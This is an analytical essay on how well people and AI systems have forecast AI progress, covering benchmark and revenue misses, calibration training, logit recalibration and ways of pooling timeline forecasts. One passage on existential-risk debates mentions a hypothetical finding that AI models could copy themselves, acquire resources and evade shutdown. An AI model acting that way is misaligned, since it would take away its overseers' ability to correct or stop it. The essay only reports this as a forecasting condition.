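They did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's organisers, who supplied a baseline of $4.7 billion based on out-of-date figures for OpenAI, when the correct baseline was about $6.4 billion. Applying the same growth rate to the correct baseline would have given about $22 billion and removed about 40% of the error.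 The participants overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, forecasting 2% when the actual figure was about 0.6%.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later. This makes sense if the two camps disagree mainly about what benchmarks mean. A forecaster can expect models to ace every test within a year or two and still think they will take decades to replace workers.

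Professional experts have underestimated benchmark scores more than the AI Digest's volunteers did. Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has polled a panel of 339 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert forecast a FrontierMath score of 75% by 2030 and the median member of the public forecast 50%. Todd reports that the best score had reached 94% by September 2026.

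The panel missed two later forecasts in much the same way. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A model scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. One reader of that article pointed out that the set had only fifteen problems. The model had solved five, while the previous leaders had solved one each, or three between them.

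Missed forecasts of METR's time horizon are harder to attribute to a small test. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, defines a system's time horizon as the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked what the time horizon at 80% success would be by the end of the year. It was then 1.5 hours. Experts forecast 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR published a result for a new Anthropic model that exceeded both forecasts.

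Todd served on the panel and made some of the same mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he was unsure whether it would stay that fast, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated all percentage points alike, even though a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can take as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% and adds two more points will soon make forecasts that are far too low.

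Todd's comparison covers eighteen months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, experts underestimated it somewhat less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and he had argued in March 2025 that AI might match humans across the board by 2030, so the ranking may slightly favor the optimists. He also reports that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

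### The Riemann hypothesis

The forecasts' most dramatic miss was in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The conjecture, made in 1859, concerns a function that governs how often prime numbers occur, and was the best-known open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs the next day.

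Just before the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was announced, the Metaculus forecast was 2035, and as recently as July it had been in the 2040s, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz adds that many users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters on the expert panel gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

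These forecasters had reasons for their caution. In August an Anthropic employee had told Claude to try to prove the hypothesis, and it failed. It made progress on a related question, raising the share of the function's zeros proven to obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. But Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) said the company did not expect those techniques to lead to a proof. Scientific American ran the story under the headline *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*. The proof came about three months later.

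A median forecast that turns out to be nine years too late doesn't prove overconfidence, because a median doesn't show how wide the forecaster's range was. Metaculus (2024) has a similar question about an AI solving any Millennium problem without human help. In June 2026 its 17 forecasters had a combined median of December 2035 but a wide range, with 26.5% of their probability before 2030 and a quarter after August 2045. Someone with that range should have been only moderately surprised in November.

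Claude's own forecast is a much clearer case of overconfidence. It put the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. If we assume for simplicity that a proof is equally likely in each year the problem remains open, the Metaculus median of nine years away implies a chance of about 0.8% in 40 days, sixteen times Claude's figure. Under the same assumption, Claude's figure implies a median about 150 years away. The assumption is crude, since anyone who expects AI to improve will put less probability on the first few weeks, but it is hard to see how that could justify such a low number after the autumn's mathematical results.

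According to Mowshowitz, Claude's biggest mistake was to overlook the evidence in the question itself, since people seldom ask whether a 167-year-old problem will be solved within 40 days unless something has happened. The day before the announcement, Scott Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. Good scores on elections and share prices evidently don't guarantee sensible probabilities for an unprecedented breakthrough.

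People may then have overcorrected. Within a week, the probability on a prediction market that P versus NP would be solved before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. (This Millennium problem asks whether every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve.) Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction, though he also thinks 5% was too low.

The panel's forecasts for the Millennium problems look reasonable by comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts and 58 superforecasters on AI and science in August and September 2025. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or help substantially, by 2040. For 2030, the medians were 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. In November 2025, 230 forecasters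 on Metaculus gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium problem, in response to isinlor's (2020) question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*

AI solved two of the problems within fifteen months of the panel's survey, but that doesn't settle the panel's question. For that question, a problem is solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute recognises the solution. The institute waits at least two years after publication, and it took seven to recognise the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the only solution it had recognised before. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the interview, therefore gave a probability of only 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Some of the others who said 20% for 2030 may have expected a proof by then but doubted that the institute would certify it in time.

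### Forecasts that were too fast

Company leaders' predicted dates have failed more publicly. AI Forecast Ledger, a small website, had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026 in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) and marked four as missed. For 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code, Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce, and Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of the year. The fourth miss was by a scientist, Geoffrey Hinton, who thought AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. The one prediction that came true was the olympiad gold medal, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

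The site collects the most prominent predictions, which are probably less accurate than average. By Todd's more favorable rule of thumb, things the leaders expected within six months took six to eighteen months. An error of up to a year is small for most purposes. But if the same proportion held for longer forecasts, something they expected within five years could take fifteen. Nobody has a long enough track record to check whether it does.

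*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a more detailed example. It describes month by month how AI might automate coding and then surpass human abilities during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo scored their own work in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a year of predicted progress had taken about eighteen months. They raised the figure to 75% in July 2026, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70% to 90% in August.

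These averages hide misses on both sides. The scenario had models scoring 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation rose more slowly than in the scenario, but its revenue rose slightly faster, to about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. The average also depends on how one takes it, because weighting each prediction equally, instead of each category, raises the first grade from about 65% to 75%. The authors meant the scenario as the single most likely course of events, as Todd points out, and their median dates were later. Progress somewhat slower than the scenario is therefore close to what they expected. (In November 2026 their forecasting model failed in the other direction: it had given a chance of less than 4% to the speed-up that METR's estimate for Anthropic implied, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues admit in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*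 (2026).)

The best-controlled evidence of excessive optimism comes from an experiment by METR in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked through 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and experts in economics and machine learning expected it to cut the time by nearly 40%. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. After finishing, they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

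The experiment covered a few expert programmers and the tools of early 2025, and the slowdown didn't last. In February 2026 METR estimated that AI was speeding programmers up by a factor of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought this estimate was too low, because people who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part, as Lifland and colleagues explain. Still, the programmers in the experiment misjudged work they had just done, which remains worrying. In April 2026 Anthropic's staff reported an average fourfold speed-up in an internal survey, and a self-reported figure like that needs an independent check before anyone uses it in a forecast.

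The misses suggest that forecasters since 2022 have mostly been too slow about test scores and mathematics, and more often too fast about practical usefulness. Epoch AI quotes a similar observation by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that models become impressive when optimists expect and useful only when sceptics expect. But revenue, which is a rough measure of usefulness because customers have to pay, has exceeded even optimists' forecasts. *AI 2027* forecast that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

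### Ranges that cannot all be right

Some overprecision is detectable before the outcomes are known. Suppose half of a group gives 90% ranges that end before 2035, and the other half gives ranges that start after 2040. At least half of the group will be wrong, although each member claimed only a 10% chance of being wrong.

The expert panel allows a more general version of this test. Let $m_i$ be each expert's central estimate of some quantity, $\bar m$ the average of those estimates and $x$ the value that the quantity eventually takes. Then

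$$\text{average of }(m_i-x)^2 = \text{average of }(m_i-\bar m)^2 + (\bar m-x)^2.$$

The left side is the experts' average squared error. The first term on the right measures how much they disagree, and we can calculate it today. The last term is never negative, so the average squared error can't be smaller than the disagreement. If the experts' ranges are well calibrated, the variance of each expert's own distribution should match the left side on average over many questions.

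Murphy and colleagues calculated that 49% of the total variation in the panel's forecasts came from uncertainty within each expert's answer and 51% from disagreement between experts. The experts' stated uncertainty therefore roughly covers their disagreement, but their ranges are wide enough only if the panel's average turns out to be almost exactly right. If the average is off by about as much as the experts typically differ from it, their ranges are about 30% too narrow, and an 80% range would contain the outcome only about 62% of the time (assuming bell curves).

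This estimate is rough because the split is an average over many different questions, and Murphy and colleagues had to make assumptions to turn a few numbers from each expert into a full distribution. Some of the disagreement also probably comes from carelessness, and random slips can look like overconfidence. But the panel's average has already been far off on several benchmarks, and a quarter of the experts gave less than a 30% chance that AI would help solve a Millennium problem by 2040, while another quarter gave more than 81%. Whoever was right, an outsider who consulted one of those experts would have heard far more certainty than the panel as a whole could support.

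## Can forecasters be trained out of overconfidence?

Forecasters can learn to be less overconfident about questions that are answered within days or months. Some training methods teach them how much to trust their own confidence, while others try to make them consider outcomes they have overlooked. Nobody has yet shown that any of these methods works for forecasts decades ahead.

### Feedback on past answers

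The simplest method is to answer hundreds of questions, state a probability for each answer and then look up the results. A forecaster might discover that she is right only 65% of the time when she feels 80% sure. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* suggests that she should say 65% whenever she feels 80% sure. She changes only the number she states, so she doesn't need to know more about the subject or reason about it differently.

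Most calibration training uses trivia questions because the answers must already be known. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, tested whether the training helped with real forecasts. In their exploratory study, 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over eleven weeks. Less than half an hour of the more challenging version of the training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved accuracy.

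People can also learn from other people's mistakes. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian security officials from more than forty countries. Each official estimated the chances that thirty to forty statements were true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When officials gave a statement a 90% chance, it was true 57% of the time. In some of the surveys, officials chosen at random first spent about two minutes on a graph of how overconfident earlier participants had been, with a note that almost all of them would have scored better by being less certain. Officials who saw the graph had a better average Brier score (0.274) than those who didn't (0.291).

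That is a good improvement for two minutes, but the officials would have scored 0.250 by giving every statement a 50% chance of being true. About 91% of the improvement came from lower certainty, so the graph made them more cautious without making them much better at telling true statements from false ones. Each official took only one survey, and the effect may have worn off by the following week.

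Advice to be less certain also helps only people who are too certain. Friedman recommends that an official who thinks something is likely should treat its chance as closer to 60% than 90%. Moving from 90% to 60% lowers the expected Brier score (lower is better) by about 0.11 for someone whose 90% statements come true 57% of the time, but raises it by 0.09 for a weather forecaster whose 90% forecasts come true 90% of the time. The advice would also have made the intelligence analysts whom Mandel and Barnes found to be underconfident less accurate. For forecasters who have a track record, feedback on that record avoids this problem.

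### Thinking of more outcomes

Warning a forecaster about overconfidence doesn't show her what she has missed. In 1980 Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people to choose between two answers to a question and say how sure they were. Those who first had to consider evidence against their choice were less confident. The researchers attributed this to people looking harder for evidence that supports their beliefs than for evidence against them.

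Friedman's survey shows this one-sidedness. Some officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, while others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average estimates should add up to at most 100%, but across 280 questions the mean total for such pairs was 110%. People seem to find it easier to imagine why a statement might be true than why it might be false. An expert who expects transformative AI by 2030 could therefore try to explain why it still hadn't arrived in 2050, and a colleague who expects it in 2070 could try to explain how it came in 2029.

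Another method makes people consider every possible outcome. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, divided the whole range of answers into bins and asked people for the probability of each. For a temperature forecast the bins were below 40°F, 40 to 49°F and so on, and the probabilities had to add up to 100%. The researchers then worked out a 90% range from the bins and compared it with ranges that people had stated directly. Both should have contained the correct answer 90% of the time:

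| Question | Range stated directly | Range worked out from bins |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead | 74% | 88% |
| Temperature in Washington a month ahead | 29% | 74% |
| Years in which US presidents were first elected | 54% | 77% |

(The 29% comes from only 24 people.) The middles of the ranges were no closer to the correct answers, so the bins hadn't improved people's best guesses. For the presidents, the bins just produced wider ranges, 36 years instead of 18. People who had filled in bins first also gave wider ranges when they later stated them directly, and Haran and colleagues took this as a sign that the exercise had changed how people thought.

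Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that the form itself was widening people's ranges. Someone who sees a row of empty boxes may feel obliged to put something in each, even for outcomes she considers impossible, which would widen her range without making her less sure. In ten experiments, participants made a best guess, such as how many points a football team would score. Some, chosen at random, then filled in the boxes, and everyone answered the same questions about their confidence in the guess. In one experiment, they could take 20 cents or bet on their guess for a chance to win 40.

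Filling in the bins sometimes made no difference but usually made people more confident. Hu and Simmons had expected the opposite. They think assigning probabilities reinforces what people already believe. They also failed to reproduce the effect on later ranges.

The two results are compatible, because a person can put a little probability in the distant bins and still be too sure of her best guess. A funder who sees only the stated range is better off if it contains the answer 77% of the time instead of 54%, however sure the forecaster felt. But if the form is what widens the range, the width depends partly on how the form is designed. In the Washington experiment, people who saw twenty bins put some probability in 6.4 of them on average, and people who saw ten used 4.2. Because each of the twenty bins was smaller, the first group's ranges were still narrower. A survey on transformative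 AI might well get wider ranges if it offered dates by decade than if it offered them in two-year steps.

Technical experts may also overlook causes that lie outside the technology. Savage and colleagues proposed in 2021 that these experts work in several rounds with people who understand public policy and how new technologies spread. In a pilot study, forecasters who received briefings on policy, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than forecasters who had no help. The approach makes sense given the energy forecasts, since Meng and colleagues attributed the unexpected falls in cost largely to policies and market forces.

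Wider ranges aren't necessarily better, though. A standard scoring rule for 80% ranges adds the width of the range to ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, and lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster expects some technology between 2030 and 2040, then widens her range to 2028 to 2060 after a briefing. If the technology arrives in 2035, the original range scores 10 and the new one 32, so the briefing made her forecast worse. If it arrives in 2045, the original range scores 60 and the new one still scores 32. We therefore need many outcomes to judge whether briefed forecasters widen their ranges by the right amount. A briefing might also lead them to widen their ranges on the wrong side. One focused on regulation and public opposition, for example, would probably add later dates but few earlier ones.

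### The Good Judgment Project's training

The best evidence on training comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, one of five university teams, recruited thousands of volunteers and chose at random which of them to train. The volunteers answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012, and could revise their forecasts until a question closed.

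Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, describe the first two years. The training took about 45 minutes. It taught people to start from similar past cases, average the estimates of polls, models and expert panels, extend trends with care, and watch for overconfidence. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, followed the experiment for all four years:

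| Year | Brier score without training | Brier score with training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2012–13 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

(The tournament used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, in which answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5.)

The training's benefit lasted a whole season, about nine months. It is less clear what happens after that, because the team revised the training every year and participants could go back to it whenever they liked.

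Mellers and colleagues found that training made forecasters less overconfident, which improved their calibration, and also improved their resolution, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. They didn't work out how much of the gain came from each, but the evidence for better resolution was much stronger, while the improvement in calibration was only just statistically significant. One reason may be that the untrained forecasters were already fairly well calibrated, so they had less to correct than Friedman's officials.

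Forecasts of 100% were the worst calibrated. Those made early in a question's life were right about 70% of the time, and those made near the end about 90%. Mellers and colleagues blame people for failing to revise their forecasts as news came in. Superforecasters made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, while people in ordinary teams made 1.6. Taking part in an earlier year didn't help by itself, according to Chang and colleagues, but in the first three years people who forecast more often on each question tended to be more accurate.

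It is hard to say which part of the training mattered most. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick a box to show which of the training's principles they had used, and they scored best when they had compared the event with similar past cases. But they chose when to tick the box, and may have done so mainly on questions where good comparisons were easy to find, which is not the case for transformative AI.

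Training didn't protect forecasters from surprises either. One question asked whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the usual rate for such events, and sensibly lowered the figure as weeks passed without incident. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone.

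### Does the training carry over to transformative AI?

Questions in the first two years of the tournament stayed open for 102 days on average, and participants saw their scores. The organisers also chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Someone forecasting the arrival of transformative AI will probably wait much longer for a single result, and may need to distinguish a 1% chance from a 5% chance.

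Many experts get no feedback even on short-range forecasts, because they avoid numbers. Tetlock points out in Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* that "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. Well-known experts have little reason to be more precise, since being wrong could damage their reputations.

An AI researcher could practise on next year's benchmark scores. This would probably improve her one-year forecasts, but she could still be badly overconfident about 2045, because a correction that works for one year may be too small for twenty. The economists Del Negro studied stated about the right amount of uncertainty for the near term but too little for forecasts more than a year ahead.

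Forecasting skill may not carry over from one subject to another. Superforecasters had excellent records on geopolitics, but they gave lower probabilities to recent AI progress than the experts did.

Long discussion doesn't seem to be a substitute for feedback. After its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. One group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25%, and the other at 0.1%. They spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments, but their estimates hardly moved, as the institute's research director explains in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The groups disagreed about the risk even though both thought AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental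 work by 2100.

The organisers also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might bring the groups' forecasts closer together. The participants estimated that the best of these questions would close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap. That estimate may be too low, because it depends on how likely each side thinks a surprising answer is. The sceptics said their forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1% if independent testers found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown, but they gave this finding only a 1% chance. If they were overconfident in ruling it out, their forecasts would probably change more in the coming years than they expected.

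### AI systems as forecasting aids

A forecaster who can't get feedback might still get help from an AI system. Schoenegger and colleagues tested this in 2024 with the language models of the time. People who could consult a good model forecast more accurately than people who had a much weaker one, even when the researchers had told the good model to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The help evidently didn't depend on well-calibrated advice. The experiment is stronger evidence that AI assistants improve accuracy than that they reduce overconfidence.

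AI systems have since become much better forecasters. In spring 2025, ten professional forecasters clearly beat the ten best bots on Metaculus, by about 20 points per question (Wilson and Bash, *Q2 AI Benchmark Results*, 2025). By spring 2026 the professionals' lead had almost disappeared, and on questions from May to August 2026 it was 0.26 points, a statistical tie (Ben Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026).

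ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, shows a similar trend. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the best language model had a Brier score of 0.101 in October 2025, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. By July 2026 the models had probably caught up, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

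Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, questions what this parity means. On some of the test's questions, forecasters receive the current price from a prediction market, which is already a good forecast. By August 2026 the test had scored 527 forecasters, and none had beaten that price by more than luck could explain. The superforecasters' median was nearly as accurate as the price, but a bot could also come close by copying it. Copying would not work as well for transformative AI, because no equally reliable price is available.

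The Metaculus questions also closed within months. One from spring 2026 was about how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. A bot that matches professionals on such questions can check a forecaster's short-range estimates and quickly list reasons why she might be wrong. Its record is weak evidence of how well it judges unprecedented events. Claude's 0.05% estimate for the Riemann hypothesis is a reason to check that judgment too.

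## Can a forecast be corrected after it is made?

People who use forecasts can adjust them even if the forecasters never change. Recalibration means changing stated probabilities by a rule learned from past errors. The usual rule works with the odds, which are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The natural logarithm of the odds is called the logit, and the rule multiplies it by a constant *a*:

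$$\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad \operatorname{logit}(p')=a\times\operatorname{logit}(p).$$

Here *p* is the stated probability and *p′* the corrected one. A value of *a* below 1 moves the forecast towards 50%, and a value above 1 extremises it, which means moving it towards 0 or 100%. A forecast of exactly 50% does not change.

Multiplying the logit by *a* is the same as raising the odds to the power *a*, which is easier to do by hand. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning olympiad gold by 2025, or odds of 0.0235. If *a* = 0.5, we take the square root of the odds and get 0.153, a probability of about 13%. If *a* = 2, we square the odds and get a probability of about 0.06%. The two probabilities differ by a factor of more than 200, so the corrected forecast depends heavily on how *a* is chosen.

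### Estimating *a* from past questions

The standard method is to take questions whose answers are known and find the value of *a* that would have given the best Brier score. Suppose a forecaster gave ten events a 90% chance, of which seven happened, and another ten a 70% chance, of which six happened. Her Brier score is 0.25, the same as if she had said 50% every time. The best value of *a* is about 0.4. It changes her 90% to 71% and her 70% to 58%, and her score improves to 0.225.

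But twenty questions are far too few. If nine of her 90% events had happened instead of seven, the best value would have been about 0.8, and a 2.3% forecast from her would be corrected to 5% instead of 18%.

The rule also treats 50% as neutral, which makes no sense for some questions. Suppose someone is sure that transformative AI will arrive within twenty years and gives each year a 5% chance. Shrinking each figure toward 50% with *a* = 0.5 raises it to 19%, and the total to 373%. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* notes that measuring the adjustment from a prior probability, the chance one would have given before hearing the forecasts, is more precise. If the prior is 5% for each year, the forecast doesn't change.

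For a timeline, the rule is simpler to apply to the probability of arrival *by* each date. With *a* = 0.5, a timeline with 10% by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2060 becomes 25%, 50% and 75%. The range is much wider, but the median is still 2040. The rule can correct overprecision, but it won't help a forecaster whose median dates are always too late. Correcting that bias would take a second constant, added to the logit, and more resolved questions to estimate it.

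### Overconfident people, underconfident averages

Studies of forecasting tournaments have mostly found that *a* should be above 1, which makes forecasts more extreme. This is compatible with the evidence that experts are too sure of themselves, because the studies adjust the average of many people's forecasts, and an average can be underconfident even if everyone in the group is overconfident.

Suppose three forecasters answer yes-or-no questions, with no reason in advance to favour either answer. Each gives an 80% chance to the answer she prefers but is right only 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. When all three agree, their average forecast is 80%, but they are right 93% of the time. When they split two against one, the average gives the majority's answer a 60% chance, but that answer is right 70% of the time. Extremising the average with *a* = 2 changes 80% to 94% and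 60% to 69%, both close to the actual frequencies.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why combined forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. One cause is that probabilities can't go above 100%. If the evidence justifies 90%, a forecaster can be at most 10 points too high but up to 90 points too low, so random errors pull the average towards 50%. The median mostly avoids this problem. The other cause affects the median too. A sensible forecaster knows she hasn't seen all the evidence and lowers her confidence accordingly, but the group as a whole has seen more of it than she has.

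How far to extremise depends on how much of the evidence the forecasters share. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Someone who has seen it land heads once should give heads a two-thirds chance on the next toss. If two people saw the same toss, their average of two-thirds is correct. If they saw different tosses and both were heads, the correct figure is three-quarters, which requires *a* = 1.6. If ten people had each seen a different toss land heads, each would still say two-thirds, but the correct figure would be 92%, which requires *a* = 3.5.

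Baron and colleagues estimated *a* from 80 yes-or-no questions in the first year of the Good Judgment Project. They split the forecasters on each question by how expert they considered themselves:

| Forecasts pooled | Best value of *a* | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| More expert, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
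| Less expert, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The self-rated experts needed less extremising, presumably because they thought they had more of the evidence and so moderated their forecasts less. The improvements are probably somewhat overstated, since the same questions were used to choose *a* and to test it. Leaving out one question at a time made *a* vary by only 0.03 to 0.09, but this understates the uncertainty because the reruns share nearly all their data. The usual conversion for such tests gives a standard error of roughly 0.3 to 0.8.

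Other work supports adjusting forecasts. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, used data from over 1,300 experts to develop a rule that averages the logits and then moves the resulting probability closer to 0 or 1. Turner et al. (2014), in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, recalibrated each person's forecasts before averaging the logits. This improved the Brier score by 26.7% over a simple average.

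*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* objects that *a* is an extra number for the analyst to choose, which makes it easier to fit past results by luck. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) calls the common techniques ad hoc because they try to repair an average that doesn't reflect how people form forecasts.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Suppose the three forecasters in the earlier example all rely on the same source, so they always agree, and they are right 70% of the time. Their average of 80% is already overconfident, and extremising it to 94% raises their Brier score from 0.22 to 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by saying 50%. When their errors were independent, extremising improved the score only from 0.170 to 0.157. The harm when they share a source is about four times the benefit when their errors are independent,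 so extremising makes sense here only for someone at least 80% sure that the errors are independent.

Forecasters' errors about transformative AI are unlikely to be independent. The experts read the same papers and look at the same benchmark charts, and the superforecasters' low probabilities for all four AI outcomes in the tournament look like one shared mistake. Baron and colleagues also expect a question to need less extremising when much of its uncertainty comes from information that nobody has, which is true of most of what will decide whether transformative AI arrives by 2045. They found cases where the best value of *a* was below 1, presumably because the original forecasts were much too extreme.

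Shrinking would have helped the superforecasters. With *a* = 0.5, their average probability for the four AI outcomes rises from 9.7% to 23%, close to the experts' 24.6%. But we can't use those outcomes to estimate *a*. All four happened, and the superforecasters gave each less than a 50% chance, so the fit keeps improving as *a* becomes more negative, which would mean believing the opposite of whatever superforecasters say. A usable estimate would need a list of AI questions drawn up in advance, including some about advances that forecasters expected but that didn't happen. We couldn't simply use the tournament's other questions instead, because the errors on green technology went the opposite way.

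### Averaging probabilities or averaging dates

There are two common ways to combine whole timelines. The linear pool averages the probabilities that forecasters give for arrival by each year. Quantile averaging takes the year by which each forecaster gives a 10% chance and averages those years, then does the same for 50%, 90% and so on. Here are both methods applied to three invented timelines, which I assume to be bell curves:

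| Timeline | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early forecaster | 2029 | 2031 | 2033 |
| Middle forecaster | 2038 | 2043 | 2048 |
| Late forecaster | 2060 | 2070 | 2080 |
| Probabilities averaged (linear pool) | 2030 | 2043 | 2074 |
| Years averaged (quantile averaging) | 2042 | 2048 | 2054 |

The three forecasters disagree by decades, but quantile averaging, which averages their years, hides this by producing an 80% range only twelve years wide. It implies a 0.2% chance that transformative AI will arrive by 2035, although one of the three is almost certain it will. A linear pool, which averages their probabilities instead, gives 34%, and its range is wider because it reflects their disagreement.

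Both averages have the same mean, 2048, but quantile averaging always gives a narrower distribution than the linear pool, as Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) show in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* They consider this a possible advantage, and there is good reason to think the linear pool can be too wide. Its variance is the average variance of the individual forecasts plus the disagreement between them. The squared error of the average date is the individuals' average squared error minus their disagreement, by the identity used earlier for the expert panel. If the individuals' stated uncertainty matches their errors, the pool's variance is therefore larger than its squared error by twice the disagreement. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves a more general version of this result.

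However, this assumes that individual forecasters aren't overconfident. In the expert panel on AI, disagreement between experts made up 51% of the total variation. A linear pool of that panel would be too narrow if the panel's average were typically wrong by more than 1.4 times the experts' usual distance from it. Its errors could easily be that large, given how far off it has been on some benchmarks.

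Quantile averaging has a poor record with expert judgments. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, tested it on 49 studies, and in 28 of them the averaged ranges missed the true values so badly that chance was an unlikely explanation. However, a review, *Forecast combinations* (2022), cites work by Busetti in which quantile averaging did better than the linear pool when the individual forecasts had large biases.

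I would average the forecasters' probabilities rather than their dates. People who expect transformative AI in 2031 and people who expect it in 2070 usually have different theories of what drives progress, and a date halfway between may be one that neither theory supports. Averaging the dates would be sensible if the forecasts differed only by small random errors.

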